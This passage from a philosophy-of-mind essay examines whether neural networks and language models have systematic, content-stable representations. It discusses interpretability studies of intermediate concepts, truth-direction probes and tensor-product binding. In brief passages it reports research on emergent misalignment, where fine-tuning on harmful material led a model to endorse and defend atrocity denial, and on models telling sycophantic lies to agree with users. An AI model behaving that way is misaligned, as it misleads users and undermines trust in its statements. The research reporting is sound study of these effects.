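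The same test should be run on the trained room network, using a direction in its hidden activity instead of a single unit. To find the direction, a researcher would compare the hidden patterns for inputs that mention only an oven or a stove with those for bedrooms and offices. She would then present "toaster" or "refrigerator", which she hadn't used to find the direction, and reset the hidden pattern's position along it to the average for rooms that aren't kitchens. If the sink, the cupboard and the coffeepot all disappear from the output, the network's inferences from toasters and refrigerators depend on the same state as its inferences from ovens and stoves. The input "window" should still produce drapes in the output; if it doesn't, she has merely damaged the network. She should also try the reverse, moving the pattern for an uninformative input to the kitchen end of the direction, to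 see whether all the kitchen items appear in the output.

The result could easily be mixed. Blocking the direction might stop the network from inferring a cupboard but only weaken its inference to a sink, since bathrooms have sinks too and the network may have a more specific route to them. Causal systematicity would then be a matter of degree.

### Steps that depend on particular contents

Even if K passed this test, a critic could say that the network was still relying on association. It would go from oven to *kitchen* and then to sink, and it would take the second step only because training had linked *kitchen* to sink.

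Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, offers a way to make this complaint precise. A computational step is faithful to content if its output is guaranteed, or at least likely, to be true when its input is. Shea calls a step content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents of its input and output. One example is the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", made without using the premise that dogs bark. It works because dogs bark, and it can't be used to draw conclusions about parrots. By contrast, the step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because the same procedure would work if the premises were that all meerkats are skittish and Abe is a meerkat.

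Shea proposes understanding the old contrast between association and rule in this way. An association, as a style of computation, is a disposition to move from certain specific contents to certain others, and a rule is a procedure that treats all its inputs the same way. This separates how a system computes from how it learned. A network that learned its weights entirely from co-occurrences could still apply a rule. Shea mentions one that learned to identify which item fills a given role in a story, even when the right answer went against the correlations in its training.

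Shea thinks that most of the learned steps in a basic deep network (one with several hidden layers) are content-specific. Knowing which images should be labelled "train" is almost no help in working out which should be labelled "cherry", and training has to install both dispositions. In image classifiers, one arrangement of edges seems to lead to one shape and a different arrangement to another. Each unit does the same arithmetic whatever the input, but Shea finds few common principles at the level of patterns across a layer, which is where he locates the representations. He treats this as an empirical question and allows for exceptions. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, some components do relatively general jobs, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

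His clearest cases of non-content-specific computation come from networks with a separate memory store. A room-completing system of this type would keep a record of every room it had processed. Given a new description, it would compare that description with each record and fill the gaps from the most similar ones. It would apply the same procedure to kitchens and operating theatres, and could use a new record immediately without retraining, but it would have more records to search with every room it stored.

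By this standard, every step in both of our room networks is content-specific, including the step from K to the sink. That doesn't exclude the networks from inference, because Shea holds that people's concepts take part in steps of both kinds. Thinkers do step directly from dogs to barking, for example. So the critic is right that the step from *kitchen* to *sink* resembles an association, but wrong to assume that thought never works that way. Davies and Shea are asking different questions. A shared kitchen state would be a common cause of many inferences about kitchens, but each inference would still depend on what kitchens in particular contain.

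Barnden points out that a network can apply a generalisation to every case without representing it. He imagines a network trained to output "atheist" for each communist living in a certain town. It gets every individual right, but it has no state that represents the generalisation that they are all atheists. It therefore can't use a rule such as "if all the communists in a town are atheists, the town qualifies for a grant", which needs the generalisation as its input. Likewise, the trained room network would add a sink to every kitchen without having any state that means *kitchens have sinks*.

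Barnden considers a way round this, in which the network switches on its own "communist" and "living in the town" units, without reference to any actual person, and checks whether "atheist" comes on. A researcher does something similar when she puts a room network into K by hand and reads off the sink. But the network would have to be able to do this for itself and keep the test separate from its conclusions about real people. Barnden points out that connectionist proposals did not usually include such abilities.

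### Unspoken steps in language models

Language models are a better place to look for mediated inference, because many questions require an intermediate conclusion that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Asking the model how it reached its answer isn't a reliable test. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention an earlier finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

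Their commentary discusses experiments on Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity pattern would change the final layer's patterns at that point in the text and at later points, and averaged this over 1,000 passages. Combining the average with the model's output weights gives a direction for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it averages.

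Researchers can also swap the amounts of two of these directions in a pattern without changing the rest of it. If a pattern contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction, the swap changes these amounts to 1 and 5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers although the word is not in the prompt. After the swap, it answers 6.

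Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate with a random alternative of the same type. The answer that fitted the new intermediate became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the "ant" direction contained a little of "6" and so supplied the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers.

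They also built a probe for each intermediate without using the lens. Each probe was an average over texts with different clues to the same intermediate and different questions about it, much like the k signs and m conclusions of the room network. They then split each probe into the part made up of lens directions, usually 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the lens part redirected the answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so only 28% of the time. When they also held the lens directions for the intermediate at their original values, swapping the remainder redirected the answer only 6% of the time. Most of the information the probe picked up about the intermediate therefore did little to produce the answer.

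Davies's requirement bears most directly on another of their experiments, in which one state had to serve several inferences. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whether the rest of the text called for the country's capital, language or continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps made the appropriate answer the model's top answer, and 101 did so when they doubled the strength of the swap. So a common state exists in many cases, though a little under half the trials failed even at double strength. These results don't make the steps non-content-specific. The model might have a general procedure for passing the country on to the right operation, but it can't work out the capital of China from the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

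Even within a single subject, the model does not use the common state for everything. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that state for a Spanish passage, the model changed the language it named, the author it suggested and the currency it gave, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Evidently it can get from the text to its Spanish continuation without the state it uses to answer questions. The comparison used only eight passages, but the contrast was sharp. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. The model's performance hardly fell on sentiment judgments and multiple-choice questions, but it fell to near zero on the two-step questions when they did this across the widest range of layers. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if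 it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

A failed swap is hard to interpret. The lens has a direction only for things a single token can name, so an intermediate such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, and swaps of number words did worst. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't line up with the words for them. The results also come mainly from one company's study of its own models, although Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on a model with public weights.

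## Whether a state keeps its content when the context changes

The 1986 room network uses the same single unit for a television whether it is in a bedroom or a living room. Rumelhart and colleagues regarded this as a simplification, and remarked that a more realistic network would represent televisions in the two rooms by different patterns.

In such a network the vehicle varies with the context, but the content may stay the same. The patterns for a television in a living room and a television in a bedroom could both mean *television*, just as the words "TV" and "television" do, or the bedroom pattern could mean *small television to watch from bed*. The patterns' effects may also differ, since a television in a living room suggests a sofa nearby and one in a bedroom doesn't. A claim that a network's states depend on context could be about the vehicles, the contents or the effects, and evidence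 about one is often poor evidence about the others.

### Televisions and coffee

Paul Smolensky gave the best-known example of a vehicle that varies with context in a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn in the late 1980s. Suppose a network represents a cup of coffee by microfeatures such as an upright container, a curved porcelain surface, a finger-sized handle, hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. To find the network's representation of coffee, Smolensky subtracts the pattern for an empty cup. That removes the container, the porcelain surface and the handle, and leaves hot brown liquid touching porcelain, with a burnt smell.

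This is a pattern for coffee in a cup. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves granules, and for a coffee tree it leaves beans. The patterns have a family resemblance, but none of them is the network's symbol for coffee in general. Smolensky wrote that the context of a symbol is inside it in this kind of network, whereas in a classical system the context consists of the other symbols around it.

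Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that constituents that change with their context can't function as classical symbols do. For instance, an inference from "there is coffee in the cup" and "coffee keeps people awake" would rest on an equivocation if "coffee" stood for hot brown liquid in one premise and for granules in the other.

Smolensky replied that symbols describe such a network only approximately. The coffee patterns are similar enough that later processing usually treats them alike, as if the network had a single symbol for coffee. On this view, some of the exceptions are useful, such as treating coffee in a cup, but not granules, as something that can scald.

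The strength of this reply depends on what the later units respond to. The table gives invented patterns across four units for two televisions, and the input each pattern sends to two later units, P and Q.

| Television | Pattern | Input to P (weights 2, 2, 0, 0) | Input to Q (weights 0, 0, 3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a bedroom | (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| In a living room | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | 3.4 | −2.4 |

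P receives the same input from both patterns, so any conclusion that depends only on P holds for televisions in general. Q can respond to the difference between the patterns. The part of the pattern that P uses would also satisfy Davies's requirement that related inferences have a common cause. Patterns with only a family resemblance may have no such shared part. Coffee in a cup may share one feature with coffee in a can, which shares a different feature with coffee on a tree. A later unit could still respond to all three, but not because of a feature common to them all.

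### Fixed weights and varying effects

Effects can vary even when the vehicle and the content stay the same. The bedsit example needed a hidden unit that comes on when a room has both a bed and a sofa. One such unit has weights of 4 from the "bed" and "sofa" inputs, a bias of −6 and the same S-shaped activation function as the trained room network.

| Room to which a sofa is added | Net input | Activation | Rise |
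|---|---|---|---|
| No bed | −6 to −2 | 0.002 to 0.119 | 0.12 |
| Bed | −2 to 2 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.76 |

The sofa adds 4 to the net input in both rooms, but this changes the unit's activation more than six times as much in the room with a bed, because the S-shaped curve is steeper there. The weights are the same in both rooms, and the "sofa" input means *sofa* in both because the modellers gave it that meaning.

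With one more unit, the effect can even reverse. Suppose the television output has a weight of 4 from each piece of furniture, a weight of −10 from this hidden unit and a bias of −2. Adding a sofa then raises the television's activation from 0.12 to 0.69 in a room without a bed, but lowers it from 0.69 to 0.06 in a room with one.

A state with a constant content should have effects that make sense given that content and whatever else the system represents. The "sofa" input meets this standard, because in those rooms a television goes with a bed or a sofa but not with both. Requiring a state to have the same effects whatever else is active would be less reasonable, because the "sofa" input would fail, and so would most beliefs, including the one about the wet street.

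A state may also seem to change content because it was labeled wrongly. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes tests in which language models read two facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, and then a question about one of the two people. Switching the question from one person to the other changed the model's internal state in a particular direction. That direction stayed nearly the same for new names and foods, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.93 (1 means identical), but it reversed when the facts came in the opposite order.

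Someone who had studied only texts that mention Ruby first might label one end of this direction "Ruby", then find that it meant "Simon" in texts that mention Simon first. If the label is "the person mentioned first", the content is the same in both kinds of text.

### A factuality direction during a conversation

Many language models have a direction that separates true sentences from false ones, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

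Their probe was a logistic regression trained on yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They supplied the answer themselves and recorded the model's activity pattern as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". This let them score both answers to every question, including the one the model wouldn't have given.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which a user declares that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the probe began scoring false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%. A probe like this may have been detecting the answer that the context calls for, which in an ordinary conversation is also the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary contexts and opposite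 day, to find a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in both.

They summarised its results in a margin score:

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The margin is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score, summed over all the questions in a set. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe mostly ranks the answers the wrong way round. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the margin.

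The researchers then replayed two conversations as if the model had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model's part starts with the spiritual power of chakras and ends with the claim that it is a god. In both cases, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

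| Questions | Correct with no prior conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras are the clearer case because what counts as a correct answer about a model's consciousness is disputable. The reversal also occurred in a live conversation with Gemma, so the replay didn't cause it. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

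Two further experiments help identify the cause. In one, a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the other, the model's role was to write a science-fiction story on request. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved much less after a story about a language model that becomes conscious than it had in the conversations. It seems to matter whether the model's own part in the conversation commits it to the claim, since an unusual claim in the context is evidently not enough to reverse the direction.

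Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, or pushing the activity pattern along a direction to change the output. With no prior conversation, the push made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. For the consciousness questions, the push worked the same way before and after the conversation.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the content changed than it looks. The television output shows that the same weights and the same content can produce opposite effects. The researchers also steered the model before it answered, using a different direction from the one in the main experiments, so they didn't test whether the factuality direction itself has any effect.

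### How far truth directions generalise

Other studies have varied the sentence instead of the conversation. Most of them measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Negation is the simplest test. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards but scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. They handled both kinds only in the middle layers.

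A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5 because it means the probe reliably detected something other than truth. It may have detected whether the city and the country belong together. Such a probe would be right about every affirmative sentence, since "Paris is in France" is true because the places match. It would be wrong about every negated sentence, since "Paris is not in Australia" is true because they don't match.

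*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. More capable models do better on this test.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, but they also ran the control needed to answer Shea's objection about untrained networks. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a set of statements for which probes on the trained model scored 1.0, so the direction comes from training and not from the probe.

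More capable models may not handle odd wording any better. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. On simple facts, their methods for separating true statements from false ones all started at 0.96 or higher, and the scores fell as the statements looked less like ordinary training text. Larger Llama models may even have lost more than smaller ones. True and false statements had become harder to separate even for new probes trained on the altered statements, so the drop can't be due only to an old direction no longer working. This looks more like a state failing to occur than a state changing its content, much as a reader may form no opinion about a sentence too garbled to follow.

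A direction that works for facts may also fail on other tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts did poorly when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city task, while one trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the best direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

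Such failures don't prove that a model has no common truth direction, because a probe may have missed it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes transferred well from one kind to another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on every kind, so a general direction exists. But steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The direction that generalises best may therefore not be one the model uses.

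Adding context also changes the vehicle. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) calculated the difference between a model's states for true and false completions, first without and then with a relevant passage. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the directions of these two differences were almost perpendicular in early layers and much closer in the middle layers, but never identical. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of the Llama model, a contradicting passage turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. An agreeing passage turned it anywhere from about 10 degrees less to about 2 degrees more than random text did.

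A truth direction should be somewhat sensitive to context, since a good premise should make its conclusion more credible. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this sensitivity with school science questions. With a logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, statements that followed from the premises had an average score of 0.78, and statements that contradicted them averaged 0.24. Without the premises, both averaged 0.50. But an unrelated or scrambled premise moved the score about as far as a relevant one did. When the researchers trained the probe with premises present, irrelevant premises still had more than half the effect of relevant ones.

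In a 13-billion-parameter model, moving an affirmed premise towards the "false" end of the direction lowered the score of statements that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the score of statements that contradicted it. So a premise's position on the direction has some influence on how the model handles the conclusion, and is not merely a by-product of processing.

Further training can leave a model's truth direction in place. *Social Priors* (2026) reports fitting a truth direction to Qwen3-32B and applying it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, where it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new true and false statements. The fine-tuned models had also learned different accounts of the world. Negating a claim that a model had come to accept lowered the claim's score along the direction, and negating a claim that the model rejected raised it. A direction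 that responded only to familiar topics would not have produced these changes.

### Three readings of the reversal

After the chakras conversation, a false answer about chakras lies where true answers used to lie. Answers to general questions, such as those about sound waves, still lie on their usual sides at the same point in the conversation. It is therefore simpler to say that the direction means the same as before and that the model has placed the answers about chakras differently on it. If the direction's content had changed, so that its "factual" end now meant *non-factual*, the change would have to apply to chakras but not to sound waves.

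A second possibility is that the probe never tracked truth. This is plausible for the early layers, where negation reverses the scores, and for the first probe, which failed on opposite day. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture a mixture of facts and widely held beliefs. Training on opposite day rules out the interpretation that the probe tracks the answer the instructions call for, but it leaves others open. The speaker on opposite day says false things without believing them, so a direction that still works there could represent what the speaker sincerely believes.

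Lampinen and colleagues favour the reading that the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. The content would then be constant, just as a clock set to local time always shows local time, though the hour differs between Tokyo and Paris. This reading explains why the margin changes greatly with the speaker in the argument and why a story has little effect. But accepting it means accepting much of the second reading, because "true for this speaker" is not the same content as "true".

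Evidence from deliberate role-play fits this reading less well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and scored false statements that the figure would have accepted, for instance that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised these scores by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting also made little difference.

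Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment raised scores by 0.28 for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities. They also tested how firmly each kind of model held to false claims by presenting a claim as the model's own statement and then objecting that many experts disagree. The historical characters defended their claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 56% of the time. When a further question depended on the claim, the historical characters reasoned from it in 35% of cases and the misaligned model in 82%.

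It is unclear why a conversation about chakras reverses a truth direction while having the model play Darwin barely moves one. The studies used different models and probes. Lampinen and colleagues also scored the model's answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, although moving those statements to the model's turn did not significantly change their results. Perhaps a long conversation changes the model's persona more thoroughly than assigning it a role does.

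Sturgeon and colleagues found that a second probe, which separated what a historical figure would have accepted from what he would have rejected, had a direction almost exactly perpendicular to that of the truth probe. Researchers could fit both kinds of probe to Gemma and track them through the chakras conversation. If only the acceptance probe reversed, the original factuality probe probably mixed the two properties. That explanation would be much less likely if a truth probe that passed the negation test also reversed.

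Researchers could test the role reading more directly by intervening on the scripted argument. They could move one of the first speaker's premises towards the "false" end of the direction, as Schouten and colleagues did, and then check the scores of the claims that follow from it in each speaker's turn. If the direction represents truth according to the speaker, the scores should shift for the first speaker's conclusions but not for the second speaker's, unless the second has accepted the premise. If it represents truth without qualification, both sets of scores should shift.

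## Whether the representations are systematic

The 1986 room network can represent a room with both a bed and a sofa, but not which of them is on the left. The same two units would come on for either arrangement, and no other unit would record the difference. The trained version has the same 40 inputs, so its hidden units get no information about the arrangement and can't respond to it.

People can think of either arrangement, and the best-known argument against connectionism starts from this fact.

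### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn first considered an older argument, that people can understand endlessly many sentences and so must build them from reusable parts. Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected its premise, because people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow other deeply nested sentences, like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they preferred an argument that works even if thought is finite:

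1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and thought is like this in general. No mind consists of 74 unrelated thoughts.
2. Having a thought means being in a state that represents something, as connectionists agree.
3. The two thoughts go together because their states have the same parts in different arrangements, and each part has the same content in both.
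4. The nodes of a network, whether single units or groups of units, have no such parts. They only excite or inhibit one another.
5. So connectionism doesn't explain why thought is systematic, and the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which its states represent things.

Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the first premise to animals. They doubt that any animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not a picture of a triangle larger than a square. They admit that this is an empirical question but say they would bet on the answer.

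The argument about inference is similar. In a classical system, a single rule derives "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from sentences that list more people. In a network, the node for "P and Q" may excite the node for "P" while the node for "P and Q and R" has no connection to it. One could even build a network that draws the inference from premises with one, three or five parts but not from those with two, four or six. This is easy to miss in a diagram because the label "P and Q" contains the letter P, though the node it labels has no part that stands for P.

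Both arguments require each part to keep its content, and Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a family resemblance, like the one among Smolensky's coffee patterns, could be enough. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" together imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris, provided that "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. The inference can fail if the premises use different relations, even if both are transitive, meaning that each holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. "Furrier than" is transitive, for example, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

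Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network's representations have no constituents (parts that themselves represent something), the network can't explain systematicity. If they do have constituents, and the network's processes respond to them, then the network merely implements a classical system. In that case, the network would matter to psychology about as much as a computer's wiring matters to someone trying to understand a program.

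### Adding positions to the room network

The simplest way to represent arrangements is to give each one its own unit. The descriptors include 31 things that a room might contain, so "left of" would need 31 × 30, or 930, extra units. The units for *sofa left of bed* and *bed left of sofa* would have separate weights. A designer could include one unit and leave out the other, and the network would still run. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that this kind of gap never occurs in minds.

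A scheme that uses fewer units has two for each thing, such as "sofa on the left" and "sofa on the right", for a total of 62. These units can distinguish the two arrangements of a sofa and a bed, but they can't show which things are paired when a room contains two pairs. Suppose the sofa is left of the bed and, along another wall, the lamp is left of the desk. The active units are "sofa on the left", "bed on the right", "lamp on the left" and "desk on the right". The same four units would be active if the sofa were left of the desk and the lamp were left of the bed.

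Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this problem with a case in which John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. More specific units could prevent the confusion, but the network would then need roughly as many of them as there are sentences to represent. The scheme also doesn't explain why a system with one of the two units for the sofa should have the other, since they have no more in common with each other than with the unit for the television.

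### Smolensky's tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) began his work on this problem in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Here the roles are the left and right positions, and the fillers are the sofa and the bed. Each role and each filler has its own activity pattern. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The network has a separate unit for each product. To represent several bindings at once, one adds their products unit by unit.

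Here are some invented patterns with two units each: sofa = (2, 1), bed = (1, 2), left = (1, 1) and right = (1, −1). Without roles, one could only add the sofa and bed patterns, which gives (3, 3) whichever item is on the left. With roles, each binding is a matrix of four numbers. Its rows correspond to the numbers in the filler's pattern, and its columns to those in the role's.

| What the matrix represents | Top row | Bottom row |
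|---|---|---|
| Sofa on the left | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bed on the right | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sofa left of bed (sum of the two above) | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Bed on the left | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Sofa on the right | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Bed left of sofa (sum of the two above) | 3, −1 | 3, 1 |

The two arrangements have different matrices, although both use the same patterns for the sofa and the bed. The parts can also be recovered. To find what is on the left, one multiplies each row of the matrix by the pattern for *left*, adds up the results in that row and divides by 2. For the sofa to the left of the bed, this gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 and (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, which is the pattern for the sofa. Doing the same with the pattern for *right* gives (1, 2), the pattern for the bed.

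If the role patterns were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix would have the left-hand object in one column and the right-hand object in the other. NETtalk's inputs work like this, with a separate group of units for each of seven letter positions. Smolensky's method doesn't need separate groups, and in the table every unit helps represent both objects and both positions.

Adding the matrices for two pairs of objects causes the same trouble as before. Smolensky makes the underlying point with two-letter strings. However the letters and positions are represented, the sum for "ax" and "by" equals the sum for "bx" and "ay", because both contain the same four bindings. His method can avoid this through recursion, in which a whole structure fills a role in a larger one. The matrix for the sofa and the bed could fill the role *first pair*, and the matrix for the lamp and the desk the role *second pair*.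 If each new role is a pattern over two units, the result has 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, numbers.

Smolensky's method shows that a network can represent structure without a special unit for every arrangement, but not that networks must do so. A designer could allow the sofa to fill the left-hand role and never the right-hand one, and the mathematics would work just as well. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this kind of reply in 1988. They granted that one could choose to build only systematic networks, but asked what mechanism ensures that nature produces only systematic minds.

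### Structure without literal parts

The matrix for the sofa to the left of the bed doesn't contain the pattern (2, 1) the way a written sentence contains its words. The 3 in its top left corner is the sum of a 2 from the sofa and a 1 from the bed, and no unit carries either number by itself.

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the real difference between the classical and connectionist approaches is how representations combine their parts. Classical representations are concatenative, meaning that the whole physically contains its parts. Connectionist representations can be compositional without being concatenative, so he thought connectionists could explain systematicity without a classical language of thought.

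Fodor and McLaughlin replied that something counts as a classical constituent only if it is present whenever the whole is present. They argued that the constituents aren't present in a tensor product, so they can't cause anything, and no process can respond to them. Aydede observes in *Language of Thought* that they hardly argue for this last step and seem to take it as obvious.

The matrices in the table suggest that a process can respond to the arrangement of objects without taking the matrix apart. Suppose a layer of weights keeps the first column of a matrix as it is and reverses the signs in the second. It turns the matrix for the sofa to the left of the bed, with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), into one with rows (3, −1) and (3, 1), which is the matrix for the bed to the left of the sofa. The same weights swap any two objects, because the first column is always the sum of their patterns and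 the second is always the left-hand object's pattern minus the right-hand object's.

Aydede leaves open whether networks can do this in general, but denies that success would refute the language of thought. He takes that hypothesis to require representations whose contents depend on their parts and structure, and processes that respond to that structure. The classical arguments for these requirements don't settle how a physical system should meet them. A tensor network that met both would be a new kind of language of thought.

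This makes the disagreement between van Gelder and Fodor partly verbal. If Aydede is right, connectionists can show that their networks have structure and still not have an alternative to the classical theory. The question of structure matters more to someone who wants to know whether a network's hidden patterns are systematic.

### Sentences that change form without coming apart

Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, objects that the 1988 argument would prove too much. The argument starts with a network that has one unit for each concept and extends the conclusion to networks that represent concepts by patterns across many units. It makes no exception for networks that implement classical systems, although everyone agrees that those have constituent structure. Chalmers concludes that the mistake must lie in the step from single units to patterns. Defenders of Fodor and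 Pylyshyn could add the exception, but he thinks that any exception wide enough for classical implementations would probably cover other networks too.

He accepted that a network is of little interest here if it always has to extract the parts of a sentence before doing anything with it, since that would still be classical processing. So he tested whether a network could transform an encoded sentence directly.

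His experiments used two networks. The encoder was a recursive auto-associative memory, which Jordan Pollack had invented. It takes three patterns as input, passes them through a smaller hidden layer and learns to reproduce all three as output. The hidden pattern must therefore contain enough information to recover the inputs. That pattern can then serve as one of the inputs in the next step, so the network can encode phrases within phrases. For "Michael is loved by John", the network first encodes "is loved" and "by John" as one pattern each, then combines both with "Michael".

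The second network received the encoded version of an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", and learned to produce the encoded version of its passive in a single pass. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that when the encoder had trained on all the sentences and the second network on only some, the second network transformed every remaining sentence correctly. When the encoder had trained on only a random sample, generalisation was limited. The later paper attributes this limit to the patterns that Chalmers chose for individual words and reports perfect generalisation with different ones.

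These results count against Fodor and McLaughlin, because the second network responded to who loved whom without extracting the names. They are weaker evidence that training produces systematicity by itself. In the successful test, the encoder had already been trained on every sentence, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. If the choice of word patterns determines whether generalisation is limited or perfect, a connectionist still has to explain why a brain would have the patterns that work.

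### A network that learns grammar from word order

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a simple recurrent network without giving it any encoded structure. Like his 1990 network, it received one word at a time and learned to predict the next. After each word, it copied its hidden-unit activations to a set of context units, which fed back into the hidden layer along with the following word. The network could therefore keep information about earlier words.

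The sentences in Elman's 1990 experiment had only two or three words. For the new experiment, he used eight nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a full stop, with a small grammar that allowed clauses inside clauses. The input patterns for the words were again arbitrary.

In "Boys who Mary chases feed cats", the word after "chases" should be a plural verb because its subject is "boys". A network that relied only on nearby words would predict a singular verb such as "feeds", because the nearest noun is "Mary". To predict the plural, the network has to retain the number of the main subject while it processes the clause about Mary, and keep the two subjects distinct. Elman analysed the directions in which the hidden patterns varied most and found that the patterns encoded grammatical relations and how clauses were nested.

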